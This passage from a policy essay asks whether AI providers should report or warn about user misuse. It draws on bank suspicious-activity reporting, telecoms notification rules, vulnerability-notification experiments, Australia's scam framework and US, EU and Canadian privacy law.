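A bank must file a suspicious activity report (SAR) if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that a transaction involves money from a crime or is an attempt to avoid other reporting rules. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* also lists transactions that have no apparent lawful purpose, that are out of character for the customer with no reasonable explanation, or that use the bank to facilitate a crime. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank can break the rule by missing something it should have noticed. This is much stricter than a duty to report only what the bank knows, and it forces banks to monitor their customers.

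The duty generally applies at $5,000 or more, according to *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), a study by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress. The bank adds related payments together, so the six payments pass the threshold.

The bank must file a written report within 30 days of first detecting the facts, or within 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. If the crime is still going on, the bank must also phone law enforcement immediately, under the rule published by the FFIEC, a council of American bank regulators. The written report goes to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a Treasury bureau, which keeps it in a database that police and other agencies can search.

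The bank may not tell the customer, or anyone else involved in the transaction, that it has filed a report. It can still question the customer about the payments, as long as it does not reveal the report. A safe harbour prevents the customer from suing the bank for reporting him or for keeping the report secret. Counsel Stack's *Compliance, exemptions, and summons authority* reproduces the statute that contains both the ban on tipping off and the safe harbour.

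Reporting suspicious payments does not oblige a bank to stop them. BuzzFeed News' *Suspicious Activity Reports Were At The Heart Of The FinCEN Files* describes how banks could report a customer and keep processing that customer's money. A reporting duty on AI providers would have the same weakness if a provider could report a hacker and keep answering the hacker's requests.

The scammer may also have accounts at other institutions. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets registered financial institutions share information with each other to identify money laundering or terrorist activity. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), more than 7,200 institutions had registered by fiscal year 2025, and about 65,500 suspicious activity reports (SARs) mentioned such sharing, up from 48,223 the year before but still only about 1.4% of all SARs. The number of institutions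 mentioning it barely changed, so many registered institutions may rarely use the channel.

### How much police use the reports

Banks and other financial businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in fiscal 2025, up from 4.3 million in 2022. Nobody knows what share helped to solve a crime. GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) found that law enforcement agencies usually don't track whether the reports were useful, so FinCEN cannot tell banks which ones helped. The available figures measure different things, and the organisations that paid for them have different interests.

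In a 2020 study, the GAO surveyed 5,257 people at six federal law enforcement agencies. Between 2015 and 2018, more than 72% of them had used reports filed under the Bank Secrecy Act, the law that requires SARs. This shows that investigators find the database worth searching, but that could be true even if most of the reports in it were useless.

*Getting to Effectiveness*, a report by the large banks' lobby group, the Bank Policy Institute, gives a much lower figure, with law enforcement following up a median of 4% of SARs at the banks that kept records. The institute surveyed 19 of its members about their work in 2017. They reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 SARs, so roughly one alert in 25 became a report. The institute's members pay for its work and would like to file fewer reports. The 4% also excludes cases in which investigators read a report in the database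 and never contacted the bank.

Banks must also report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, even if nothing looks wrong. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) found that law enforcement had opened about 5.4% of these reports in FinCEN's portal over ten years. That figure is a poor guide to how often police read suspicious activity reports (SARs), because banks file those only after someone has found a reason for suspicion.

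FinCEN's own user survey is more positive, with 91% of respondents who search the data calling it valuable. But only about 1,400 people answered, and FinCEN warns that the response rate may limit the survey's usefulness. GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) reports that FinCEN's surveys from 2018 to 2022 had response rates of 2% to 10%.

The costs are also disputed. The GAO estimated that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost 11 banks between $14,000 and $21 million each in 2018. This was about 2% of operating expenses at the three smallest banks and less than 1% at the three largest, so a similar duty would probably take up a larger share of small AI companies' budgets. The Bank Policy Institute's 19 members spent about $2.4 billion and employed more than 14,000 people on this work, which includes checking identities and filing cash reports.

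FinCEN estimated that a suspicious activity report (SAR) takes 1.98 hours, while the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks, put it at 21.41 hours, according to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*. The Bank Policy Institute (2024) told FinCEN that its figure came from 15 banks with at least $100 billion in assets. Even at FinCEN's estimate, 4.8 million reports a year would take 9.5 million hours.

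### Why higher fines can make reports worse

In *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (2006), the economist Előd Takáts showed why raising the fine for failing to file a report can make banks' reports worse. In his model, a bank pays to check a payment and then decides whether to report it. The government fines the bank if it doesn't report the payment and the police later prove money laundering, but not if it reports an innocent customer.

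Suppose a bank handles 1,000 payments, of which 10 are money laundering, and its checks correctly classify 90% of the laundering payments and 90% of the legitimate ones. The checks mark 108 payments as suspicious, including 9 of the 10 that are laundering. If the bank reports only those 108, one report in 12 identifies actual laundering. Of the 892 payments the checks clear, one is laundering.

Suppose also that filing a report costs the bank $50, and that the police uncover one in ten of the laundering payments it doesn't report. The bank will report a payment its checks have cleared if

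fine × chance that the payment is laundering × chance that the police find out > cost of filing.

For a cleared payment, the two chances multiply to one in 8,920. The bank therefore doesn't report cleared payments as long as the fine is below $446,000, which is 8,920 times the $50 cost of a report. If the fine is higher, it is cheaper to report every payment. The police then receive 1,000 reports, of which one in a hundred is right, and the reports don't help them choose which payments to investigate.

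If the fine is very low, a bank saves money by not checking payments at all. If a check costs $10 per payment, the fine has to be at least about $17,000 for checking to be worthwhile. As fines rise from zero, prosecutions in the model first increase and then fall back to their starting level. Very high fines leave society worse off than no fines, because banks have spent money on checks and reports that don't help the police.

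The range of useful fines also depends on the cost of filing. If software cut the cost of a report from $50 to $5, the bank in the example would start reporting everything once the fine reached $44,600. Takáts foresaw that technology might have this effect, and Thomson Reuters now expects AI agents to cause a surge in SARs that could add more noise than useful intelligence. An AI provider could also automate its reports, so it might over-report even when the fines look modest.

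The American evidence fits the model but does not prove it. Fines rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001. Banks' SAR filings grew by about 20,000 a year before 2001 and by about 45,000 a year afterwards, yet money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. Prosecutors may have had other priorities after the September 2001 attacks. Still, investigators recognise the problem. "If everything is important, then nothing is important," said one investigator quoted in Mondaq's *SAR Quality Over Quantity*.

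In Italy, by contrast, banks filed more reports after officials inspected them than they otherwise would have, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) found this in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks’ suspicious transaction reporting*, using data from the central bank and the anti-money-laundering authority. A likely reason is that an inspector can see whether a bank's checks work, whereas a fine for missing a criminal punishes only the result. A regulator of AI companies should therefore spend more effort on inspecting how they review cases than on punishing each case they miss.

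Takáts suggests lower fines, a period without fines for banks that report well, and a fee for each report. Charging for reports of threats to life would be a mistake, because a small company might hesitate to report a real one.

Another remedy is to fine companies only for ignoring their own reviewers' conclusions. Takáts assumes that nobody can find out afterwards what the bank knew, but a regulator could read an AI company's record of what its reviewer found.

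### What stored reports add

Supporters of SARs reply that a report nobody reads this year may help an investigation later. An officer who already suspects someone can search the reports for that person's name, so the report doesn't have to stand out among millions of others. Takáts's argument is weaker here because he assumes that police use reports to choose whom to investigate.

The tax authority's criminal investigators appear to use the reports mostly in this way. Only 11.7% of the investigations they opened in fiscal 2025 began with a report under the Bank Secrecy Act, but in 88.6% the main suspect had at least one such report on file. Across all agencies, FinCEN counted 63.9 million searches of the data that year. Investigators in 37 successful prosecutions nominated for a FinCEN award reviewed 16,172 reports, an average of more than 400 per case.

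These numbers don't show how many of the cases would have failed without the reports. A business owner who handles a lot of cash, for example, will have reports on file whether or not he is a criminal. But the banks' 4% figure doesn't show that the other 96% are worthless.

Stored reports can also reveal trends. In August 2026, FinCEN published an analysis of 67,540 reports linked to suspected human smuggling. The number of reports fell by 62% in 2025 after peaking in 2024. Similar reports about AI-assisted fraud could show which methods are spreading, even if none led to an arrest.

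The same argument is much weaker for violent messages. A database becomes more useful as it grows, so the police would have a reason to keep files on many people who wrote something alarming and never hurt anyone. A report that is only stored also won't stop an attack planned for tomorrow.

Speed also matters in fraud cases, and FinCEN has a separate Rapid Response Program to recover stolen money. In fiscal 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses to the program. Its partners froze half of that, and $95.5 million went back to victims.

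### American reforms since 2025

Recent reforms have tried to reduce defensive reporting. In October 2025, regulators confirmed that a bank does not have to document a decision not to file a suspicious activity report (SAR), according to the NCUA (2025), which supervises credit unions. This makes sense for banks that dismiss millions of alerts a year. That reasoning is weaker as an argument against making AI companies record why they did not report a user they banned for violence, since there should be far fewer such users.

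In April 2026, FinCEN (2026) proposed letting financial institutions concentrate on higher-risk areas. Once a bank had set up a proper programme, regulators would generally reserve serious action for "significant or systemic failures", according to JD Supra's *FinCEN’s Proposed AML Regime Changes Focus on Results Not Paper*. FinCEN also acknowledged that no institution can detect every illicit payment. The proposal is close to what Takáts recommended, because banks have less reason to report everybody if they are less afraid of missing one criminal.

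But the consultancy K2 Integrity points out that the proposal does not change the SAR rules, feedback from the police or information sharing under section 314(b). Banks would still not learn which reports were useful. *Banks want AML data upgrade to complement US regulatory reform* (Haque, 2026) reported that people in the industry were still debating in October whether the overhaul would make supervision smarter or weaker.

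Congress is considering a simpler change, which is to raise the dollar thresholds for SARs. Bills in both chambers would do this, including raising the $5,000 threshold to $10,000, and the American Bankers Association supports them, according to ABA Banking Journal (2025). A House committee sent the House version, the *Financial Reporting Threshold Modernization Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), to the full House in March. FinCEN calculated that doubling the threshold would have reduced the number of SARs in 2018 by 21%. Law enforcement agencies told the GAO they would lose intelligence that helps their investigations.

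### The duty to keep quiet

Under English law, a bank must by default keep its customers' affairs confidential. In *Tournier v National Provincial and Union Bank of England* (1924), a customer had fallen behind on repaying a small overdraft. The branch manager telephoned the customer's employer to get the customer's home address, and told the employer that the customer was overdrawn and appeared to be betting. The employer did not renew his contract. The Court of Appeal held that a bank's contract with a customer includes an implied promise of confidentiality, with four exceptions.

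The case is about banks, but its exceptions are a useful test of when an AI provider would be justified in disclosing what it has seen.

| Exception | What it could justify for an AI provider | What it would not justify |
|---|---|---|
| The law compels disclosure | Reporting child sexual abuse material or obeying a court order | Handing over chats because an officer asked informally |
| There is a duty to the public to disclose | Telling the police about a serious threat to a stranger's life | Reporting a tasteless story |
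| The company's own interests require disclosure | Reporting a threat against its staff | Exposing a user to get good publicity |
| The customer consents | Alerting a trusted contact the user has chosen | Telling an employer because of a vague clause in the terms |

Only the first exception can require a company to disclose information, and the others just permit it, so *Tournier* offers little support for a general duty to report without legislation.

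The exception for a duty to the public matters most for misuse, but it is the hardest to apply because it has no threshold. Lord Justice Atkin limited disclosure to what was reasonably necessary, including to protect people against fraud or crime. A provider that follows this limit has to consider what each recipient needs to know. The manager in *Tournier* had a legitimate reason to ask for an address but did not need to mention the betting.

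A deployer complicates consent, because its agreement with the provider does not show that the end user agreed to anything. This matters little if the provider sends the deployer only reference numbers for messages the deployer already has, but much more if the provider sends those messages to an outsider. An employee who tells a workplace assistant that he is thinking of suicide has probably not consented to a report to his boss, and his case is uncomfortably close to Tournier's.

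### Copying bank reporting for AI

*Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, makes the most careful proposal to adapt bank rules to AI. A user banned by one provider can move to another, so de Mello Barreto suggests central reporting to alert other developers to the risk. Policymakers might also require providers to keep certain records, as banks do for customers and transactions.

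De Mello Barreto would limit the system to catastrophic misuse, such as attempts to build biological weapons or hack critical infrastructure. Software would scan only for signs defined in advance, and providers could not send the government unflagged conversations in bulk. They would delete the data after a set period unless a warrant required them to keep it. The police could not use the data to pursue other crimes. Independent boards would check that the monitoring did not expand, and users could sue over improper access or sharing.

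These safeguards would prevent much of what makes SARs useful to the police. Investigators search bank reports for evidence of tax crime, drug trafficking and smuggling, often years after a bank filed them for another reason. A legislature that adopted his proposal could not also expect the benefits of a large, permanent database. That loss seems acceptable, because a chat can reveal far more about someone than a payment does.

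ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists, calls the Bank Secrecy Act a "mature regulatory playbook" and wants technology companies to adapt the Act's reports and identity checks to AI-driven platforms.

The comparison between banks and AI providers works best where misuse leaves signs that software can count or match. In the smuggling reports, money-transfer companies and similar businesses said in 59% of their filings that they could not verify the relationship between sender and recipient, according to Orrick (2026). Other signs included transfers along known migration routes and heavy cash use near the southwest border. AI providers sometimes see similar signs, such as one payment card behind dozens of accounts or a file of stolen keys from unrelated companies. They could report these in a standard form without disclosing anyone's private thoughts.

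A reporting duty also works where the company reporting knows its customer. A bank has to identify the people behind a business account. FinCEN proposed in November to specify what banks must collect about each owner and to stop requiring them to repeat the check for every new account, according to Newsroom America's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements* (2026). An AI provider likewise has a deployer's contract and payment details, but it often knows little about the deployer's users. Checking every user's identity would make reports more accurate, but people could no longer ask a chatbot embarrassing questions anonymously.

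Banks' practice of reporting to a single office is worth copying for AI providers' reports to the authorities. One office could notice that three providers had each banned the same attacker. Like the screening body that Diab rejects, it could also employ staff trained to assess threats. Providers should still warn deployers and hospitals directly, because those recipients need to act quickly.

The comparison with banking fails when the evidence is free text. The meaning of a violent sentence, unlike the amount of a payment, depends on who wrote it and why, and AI companies have no equivalent of the $5,000 threshold to screen out trivial cases. FinCEN also tells banks what to look for, for example in a September 2025 notice on sexual blackmail for money. AI companies have no agreed list of warning signs for violence, and professionals' poor record of predicting it suggests that such a list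 would flag a great many harmless people.

The deadlines would need to change too. Thirty days may be reasonable for tracing old payments, but not for a threat to someone's life.

AI companies would need some version of the banks' safe harbour, or they might not report misuse for fear that a wrongly reported user would sue. But banks pay no fine for reporting an innocent person, and complete immunity from lawsuits would remove another reason to be careful. The law should protect a report only if the company makes it in good faith, after human review, and includes only the relevant messages.

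Legislators should not copy the ban on tipping off. It could stop a provider from warning the deployer or the victim, since both may be involved in the events the provider reports. An innocent user might also never find out about a mistaken report. A fixed delay, as with notices to deployers, would protect an investigation without making the secrecy permanent.

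## What notification duties have done in telecoms

Telecoms companies are a useful second comparison, after banks, because they handle huge numbers of strangers' messages, many of which reach them through other companies, as AI providers do. They mostly have to tell the customer or help the next company in the chain. Unlike banks, which report their suspicions to the government and hide them from the customer, they seldom have to tell the police what a customer has done.

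### A German family with an infected computer

Section 169 of Germany's Telecommunications Act, part of the Bundestag's *Telekommunikationsmodernisierungsgesetz* (2021), requires internet companies to tell customers without delay once they learn that the customers' equipment is causing disruption. For example, criminals might infect a family's computer and use it to flood websites with traffic. The family may notice nothing more than a slow connection, but its internet company can see the flood. Where technically possible and reasonable, the company must also point the family to tools for finding and removing the cause. It may divert some of the family's traffic if necessary to deliver the warning.

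The duty begins only when the company knows of the disruption, and it covers only users the company can already identify. The company must also pass on to its users the national cybersecurity agency's warnings about specific dangers. The police are not involved, and nobody accuses the users of wrongdoing.

A deployer whose API key has been stolen is in much the same position as the family, so a duty modelled on section 169 would require the provider to tell the deployer immediately. A German draft law would extend similar duties to digital services, which might include AI chatbots. It would not help a hospital that a service's user is attacking, because the service would have to notify only its own users.

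### Stolen call records

American phone companies keep records of whom each customer called and when, which a stalker or a blackmailer might want. If somebody obtains these records without permission, a rule from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the American telecoms regulator, requires the company to tell the police. Under the 2020 text of that rule, *Notification of customer proprietary network information security breaches*, a carrier had to notify the Secret Service and the FBI within seven business days of reasonably determining that a breach had occurred.

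Under the FCC's 2007 rules, a carrier that discovered a breach of customer records had up to seven business days to report it to the Secret Service and the FBI. Except in urgent cases, it then had to wait another seven business days before telling the customers. A woman whose stalker had obtained her call records could therefore wait nearly three weeks to find out.

This rule is an exception to the usual pattern in telecoms, but the police learn about a crime against the carrier and its customers, not what any customer has said or done.

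The FCC's *Data Breach Reporting Requirements* (2024) rewrote the rule to drop the waiting period and cover accidental leaks, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Carriers need not tell customers if they can reasonably determine that harm is unlikely, according to another firm, Perkins Coie. But when the FCC published the order, it indefinitely delayed the date the new text takes effect.

The FCC's decision to drop the waiting period supports letting an AI provider warn a hospital at once unless an authority asks for a delay. The exemption for harmless breaches would suit AI less well. A phone company knows what was in its own records, but an AI provider knows little about the hospital's network and can't safely conclude that a stolen password is useless.

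### Tracing a robocall

A robocall is an automated phone call, often from a scammer who displays a false number. It may pass through half a dozen phone companies, and each can identify only the company that passed it the call. To find the source, investigators ask the last company in the chain, then the one before it, and so on.

The FCC requires every domestic voice provider to answer a call-tracing request from the FCC, law enforcement or the industry's tracing consortium within 24 hours. The answer must identify the company that handed the call directly to the provider, according to JSI, a telecoms consultancy. Before January 2024, providers only had to respond "fully and in a timely manner". If six companies handled a call and all of them meet the 24-hour deadline, the trace takes six days at most.

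The first phone company to carry a call knows which customer it came from. If the FCC notifies that company of illegal calls, it must block similar ones. If it doesn't, the FCC can order the companies that take calls directly from it to block all of its traffic, including honest customers' calls, so even a careless company has a strong reason to cooperate.

These rules require a company to answer questions, but not to report a suspicious call on its own initiative. A similar duty to answer would be useful in AI, where several companies may stand between the user and the model. A provider that had confirmed an attack could send the request's reference number back along the chain, and each company would have 24 hours to identify the next one or, at the end, the user.

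But a trace needs a record to start from, and every company that carries a phone call has one. A scam email carries no reliable sign of which model wrote it, so a bank that receives a copy can't tell which provider to ask. A trace would have to start with a provider that had noticed the request, or with a stolen key or log that investigators had found.

Tracing also produces figures that outsiders can examine. The FCC (2026) asked for information by 1 May for its annual report on the industry's traces. A similar report on AI could count how many warnings providers sent and how many reached someone who could act.

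### Whether recipients act on a warning

Security researchers have notified thousands of organisations about flaws in their systems, then checked whether the organisations fixed them. The best-known early experiment involved Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software that let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, including passwords and encryption keys.

Nearly three weeks after Heartbleed became public in April 2014, the researchers scanned the internet and found 588,686 systems still vulnerable. They set aside devices whose owners probably couldn't fix them, then looked up the addresses networks publish for abuse reports. They split these addresses at random into two groups and wrote to the first on 28 April and the second on 7 May. They rescanned the systems every eight hours.

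A day after the first emails, 20.6% of the operators who had received one had fixed at least one system, compared with 10.8% of those not yet emailed. After eight days, the figures were 39.5% and 26.8%, so the warnings led about 13 more operators in every hundred to start fixing their systems. The share that had fixed all their systems was lower.

Only 59 of the 2,308 addresses in the first group sent a reply clearly written by a person, and 258 returned a delivery failure. Nearly all of the 59 replies were friendly, though two questioned whether the scan was legal. Yet 59% of the operators who never responded had begun to fix their systems within three weeks. An AI provider that warns a hospital and hears nothing back should therefore not assume the hospital ignored the warning.

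Operators often fixed the software but did not complete the other repairs. An attacker might already have copied a server's encryption key, so operators also needed a new key and a new certificate, the file that proves a website's identity. Among popular websites that were still vulnerable two days after the flaw became public, only 10% replaced their certificates within a month. Of those, 14% kept the old key, so the new certificate gave them no protection. A warning to a hospital should likewise explain that changing a stolen password does not remove an intruder who has already used it.

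In *You've Got Vulnerability* (2016), Li, Durumeric and colleagues tested who should receive a vulnerability warning and what it should contain. They sent some warnings to the networks' own contacts and others to national cyber-response teams, and varied the amount of detail and the language. Detailed emails sent directly to the networks worked best. Even so, most contacts took no action, many of the rest fixed only part of the problem, and reminders made no difference. An AI provider should therefore contact an organisation directly and use the national team as a fallback.

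The biggest obstacle is reaching the right person. *Hey, You Have a Problem* (2016) describes a campaign to warn the owners of vulnerable websites, in which only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports sent were received. An owner who read a report had about a 40% chance of fixing the problem. If the owners read every report that arrived, only about 2% of the reports sent would have led to a repair.

Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues ran an experiment on more than 24,000 domains to find out why warnings achieve so little (*Didn't You Hear Me?*). Spam filters and distrust were part of the reason, but the researchers found no channel clearly better than email. Finding reliable contacts on a large scale was still a problem nearly a decade later, according to *Vulnerability Disclosure or Notification?* (2025).

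Researchers gave some recipients of a warning a link that demonstrated the flaw, but found no evidence that these recipients acted more often than the others. An AI provider should still make its warnings easy to verify, but it can't count on this to get a response.

Unlike these researchers, an AI provider usually needs to reach only a few named organisations, so it can look up and telephone each one. Even that can take time, as Anthropic found in July after its own models' intrusions.

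### Emails and quarantine

Internet providers can do more than send an email, because they control the customer's connection. *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things* (Çetin, Gañán and colleagues, 2019) reports a randomised trial with a European provider whose customers had devices infected with Mirai. Mirai is malware that takes over equipment such as cameras and routers and uses it in attacks.

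One group of customers received only an email. Another received the email and was quarantined. Quarantined customers could reach only 41 approved sites, including antivirus tools, webmail and online banking, and any other site redirected them to a page about the infection. The control group received no notice for 14 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median time infected |
|---|---|---|---|
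| No notice | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| Email and quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |

The email made no measurable difference. Most of the control group got rid of Mirai without being notified, probably in part because restarting a device removes it. With groups this small, the trial could have missed a modest benefit from email. But Çetin, Altena and colleagues, who analysed 1,736 quarantines of home customers, also observe that people routinely ignore notices sent on their own.

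The wording of the message mattered less than the quarantine. An earlier group of 97 quarantined customers had seen an older, more technical message, and 88% of them were clean after 14 days, which was not a statistically significant difference from the later group's 92%. Quarantine was also fairly easy to leave, since customers could normally release themselves by filling in a form explaining how they had fixed the problem. They lost this option only after two further quarantines within 30 days.

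Emails probably worked better in the Heartbleed experiment because they went to professional network operators. Many of the Mirai customers misunderstood the problem, and some ran antivirus software on a computer to try to fix an infected camera. A large deployer with a security team is more like the network operators, but a three-person company may be more like the Mirai customers.

A duty to notify deployers should therefore require more than an email. The provider could also put the notice in the deployer's account dashboard and in the error message the deployer's software receives. If somebody has stolen an API key, the provider can block it and explain why, which is the nearest equivalent to quarantine.

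A provider can't quarantine a hospital that isn't its customer. But a hospital has a strong reason to protect its own records, whereas an infected camera mostly harms people other than its owner. None of these experiments tested a warning that a particular attacker was trying to break in, and such a warning might well get a better response.

The researchers expected that it would be hard to get internet companies to adopt quarantine, because the companies have little to gain from paying for it. AI providers are in a similar position when they warn outsiders, since they bear the cost and others benefit. That is a good reason to make the warning a legal duty.

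### Australia's Scams Prevention Framework

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework tries to connect companies that each see only part of a scam by placing duties on platforms, telecoms companies and banks together. For example, a victim might find a fake advert on social media, receive a phone call and then make a bank transfer.

Most of these duties depend on "actionable scam intelligence". The Parliament of Australia's *Provisions of the bill* explains that a company has such intelligence when there are reasonable grounds to suspect that a communication, payment or other activity on its service is a scam. The information may come from a customer, a regulator or the company's own checks. The definition also covers failed attempts, and nobody has to prove what the scammer intended.

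The company must then take reasonable steps to investigate, identify the consumers affected and disrupt the scam, according to the Treasury's *Advancing Australia’s Scams Prevention Framework through Codes and Rules* (2025). The company must also report to the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the consumer regulator, once rules require this. The ACCC can share the information with other companies and law enforcement.

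Suppose the bank customer who used an AI assistant to write scam texts is Australian. The texts ask people to pay into a particular account. When his phone company receives complaints about them, it reports the account number to the ACCC. The ACCC passes the number to the bank, which holds the money and may not have known about the texts. The phone company could not have stopped the payments itself.

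For up to 28 days, the framework also protects a company from civil liability for disrupting a suspected scam, provided that it acts in good faith, follows the framework and responds proportionately. Draft codes would require companies to reverse the disruption as soon as practicable after finding that it was not a scam, according to Mallesons' *Countdown to the SPF*. AI providers should have to do the same, for example when they have blocked a safety identifier by mistake.

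Other parts of the framework would be risky to copy. The duty to report overrides any duty of confidence the company owes, according to the law firm Dundas Lawyers, and regulators need not tell people whose information they collect or share. A person who is wrongly reported might never find out.

According to Gilbert + Tobin (2026), another law firm, penalties can reach A$50 million per contravention, and victims can sue for damages. Heavy fines combined with a duty that begins at suspicion could encourage companies to report almost everything, as banks do in Takáts's model.

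The government originally planned to start the framework on 1 July 2026, but most of it is not yet in force:

- Companies had to join the Australian Financial Complaints Authority, which will handle disputes over scam losses, by 1 September 2026, according to ASIC's *Scams Prevention Framework*, a guide from the financial regulator.
- Most duties begin on 31 March 2027. The complaints authority will start hearing cases under the framework on the same day, as Martin (2026) reports in *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework*.
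- The duty to report scam intelligence should take effect by the end of 2027. It has no force until rules specify what companies must share and how, according to the Treasury's *Guide to Scams Prevention Framework rules and sector codes consultation* (2026).

The Australian Government's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026), registered on 31 August, cover definitions and exceptions but have no part on reporting intelligence. As of December 2026, the framework therefore does not require any company to share what it knows about scams, and there are no results to show whether sharing reduces losses.

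The framework also leaves out most AI providers. It covers social media, search engines and messaging services, and the government has named pension funds, insurers and cryptocurrency businesses as the likely next sectors.

Legislators would have to do more than add AI providers to the list. The framework defines a scam as an attempt to "engage" a consumer, and someone still drafting a text with a chatbot may not have made that attempt. Yet a warning at that stage could stop the scam before anyone loses money. Legislators would have to decide how much evidence of a plan is enough, which is harder than deciding whether a text already sent to thousands of people is a scam.

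### Traffic and content

Phone and internet companies can meet most of these duties without reading or listening to what their customers say. A German internet company can recognise a flood of traffic, and an American carrier can trace a robocall from its call records. Scam texts are a partial exception, because the Australian Treasury has asked which signs in a message's content would help companies detect them. But a company that finds the same suspicious link in 50,000 texts has much stronger evidence of a scam than the wording of one message would provide.

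AI providers sometimes have evidence of this kind too. If requests made with a deployer's API key suddenly rise to a hundred times their usual number and come from a new country, the provider can alert the deployer without judging what anybody wrote. Section 169 is a good model for that notice because it requires the company to act without delay, tell someone who can fix the problem and explain how to fix it.

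Most of the misuse that worries people shows only in the words of a request, and telecoms companies' experience provides little evidence of how accurately an AI provider could interpret them. Telecoms companies also usually notify the customer, who would often be the wrong person to tell about AI misuse. A German internet company tells its customer about an infected computer because the customer will probably want to clean it. But if a man asks a chatbot how to find and kill his former wife, he is the customer who would receive the notice.

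## Whether privacy law allows reports, and whether users would still confide

A provider that warns anyone other than the user has to pass on something the user wrote in private, and privacy law may forbid that. Suppose a man uploads a spreadsheet of a hospital's patients to a chatbot, says he bought it online, and asks which patients would pay most to keep their diagnoses secret. A reviewer at the provider wants to tell the hospital that somebody has its records, but whether the provider may do so depends on the country.

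### The United States

The main obstacle in American law is the Stored Communications Act of 1986. Section 2702, which the law firm Combs Waterkotte reproduces, generally forbids companies that carry or store electronic communications to disclose the contents. The U.S. Code (2010) and de Mello Barreto describe four exceptions that matter here:

- Consent: the provider may disclose contents if the user agrees.
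- Self-protection: it may disclose what is necessary to run the service or to protect its own rights or property.
- Apparent crime: it may tell the police about contents that seem to concern a crime, but only if it obtained them inadvertently.
- Emergency: it may tell a government body if it believes in good faith that a danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay.

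None of these clearly lets the provider warn the hospital. A private hospital is neither the police nor a government body, and the blackmail probably doesn't endanger anyone's life. Self-protection covers only the provider's own property. That leaves consent, which companies usually try to obtain through their privacy policies. De Mello Barreto notes that the legal force of such consent is often in question. Even valid consent would not cover a hospital if the clause mentions only law enforcement.

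Even a report to the police might be unlawful. A court might not accept that the provider found the spreadsheet inadvertently if it had set a classifier to look for stolen data.

The Act restricts account records less, and a provider may give them to anyone except the government without needing an exception. The provider could therefore tell a private hospital the man's name and email address, but not that he has its patient records, which is what the hospital needs to know.

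The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 partly fills this gap. It lets companies share signs of a cyberattack with each other despite other laws, and those signs can include a description of stolen information. If hackers took the records, the Act would probably cover the warning. But Congress wrote it to expire in 2025 and then extended it for short periods, so it is a poor basis for a permanent duty.

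It is also uncertain whether the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots at all. *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models* (Pfefferkorn, 2026) argues that it does. For more than 20 years, courts have treated data passing between a browser and a website as electronic communications, even though the website is a computer and not a person. They have also treated search queries as the contents of communications. *Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) also argues that a prompt can qualify as an electronic communication even if no second person receives it.

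The federal government may agree, since an agent cited the Act when seeking a warrant for ChatGPT records. Pfefferkorn concedes that this is weak evidence, because the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email accounts.

In 2024, however, the California Court of Appeal ruled in a murder case that the Act does not restrict Snap and Meta, because they can use their customers' information for their own business. The state's Supreme Court agreed that September to review the case, according to GMSR's *Snap, Inc. v. Superior Court*. By the Court of Appeal's reasoning, a chatbot company that trains its models on users' conversations could warn the hospital, while one that promised never to use them might have to keep quiet.

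In the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits, Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* reports that experts on a 2026 panel thought the Act probably covers many chatbots, but that a court could decide otherwise because the Act's definitions are outdated.

Congress could settle the matter by adding an exception for warnings to organisations whose data or systems are at risk, but a state legislature could not, because federal law overrides state law. Threats of violence would need a separate change, because the emergency exception may not cover reports about a user who seems likely to attack somebody in a few months. A state that required providers to report such users might therefore be requiring them to break federal law, unless the users had consented.

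### The European Union

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of six legal bases to disclose personal data. If the man used the provider's own app, the provider is the controller and must identify a basis. If he used a deployer's product, the provider is normally only a processor. But if it decides on its own to tell the hospital, it becomes a controller for that disclosure and needs its own basis.

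The best candidate for a legal basis is legitimate interests, which can be the hospital's as well as the provider's. The disclosure must be necessary for that interest, and the user's rights must not outweigh it. A warning that describes the leaked records without naming the user would probably meet both conditions, because the hospital can act on it and the user loses very little privacy.

Reports to the police can be hard to justify under the GDPR. Its preamble describes reporting a possible crime in an individual case as a legitimate interest. But in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that Meta could not, in principle, rely on legitimate interest to share information with the police to prevent and detect crime, because that purpose is unrelated to its business. Meta could share the information if a law required it to.

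One way to reconcile the two is to let a company report a single crime it comes across, but allow a regular reporting programme only if a law provides for it. A duty such as the one in Article 18 of the Digital Services Act would then give a provider firmer legal ground than its own voluntary policy. When there is an immediate threat to life, the provider can also rely on the legal basis of protecting a person's vital interests.

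Article 10 of the GDPR further restricts data about criminal convictions and offences, which a private company may handle only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. A conviction clearly counts, but it is less clear whether a reviewer's suspicion does. The provider can reduce the risk by telling the hospital what it found without naming or accusing the man.

### Canada

Canada's *Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act* (2000) allows a company to disclose personal information to a government institution without consent, on its own initiative, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the information relates to a breach of the law, including one that is about to happen. The breach doesn't have to endanger anyone's life, and it doesn't matter whether the company found the information by accident.

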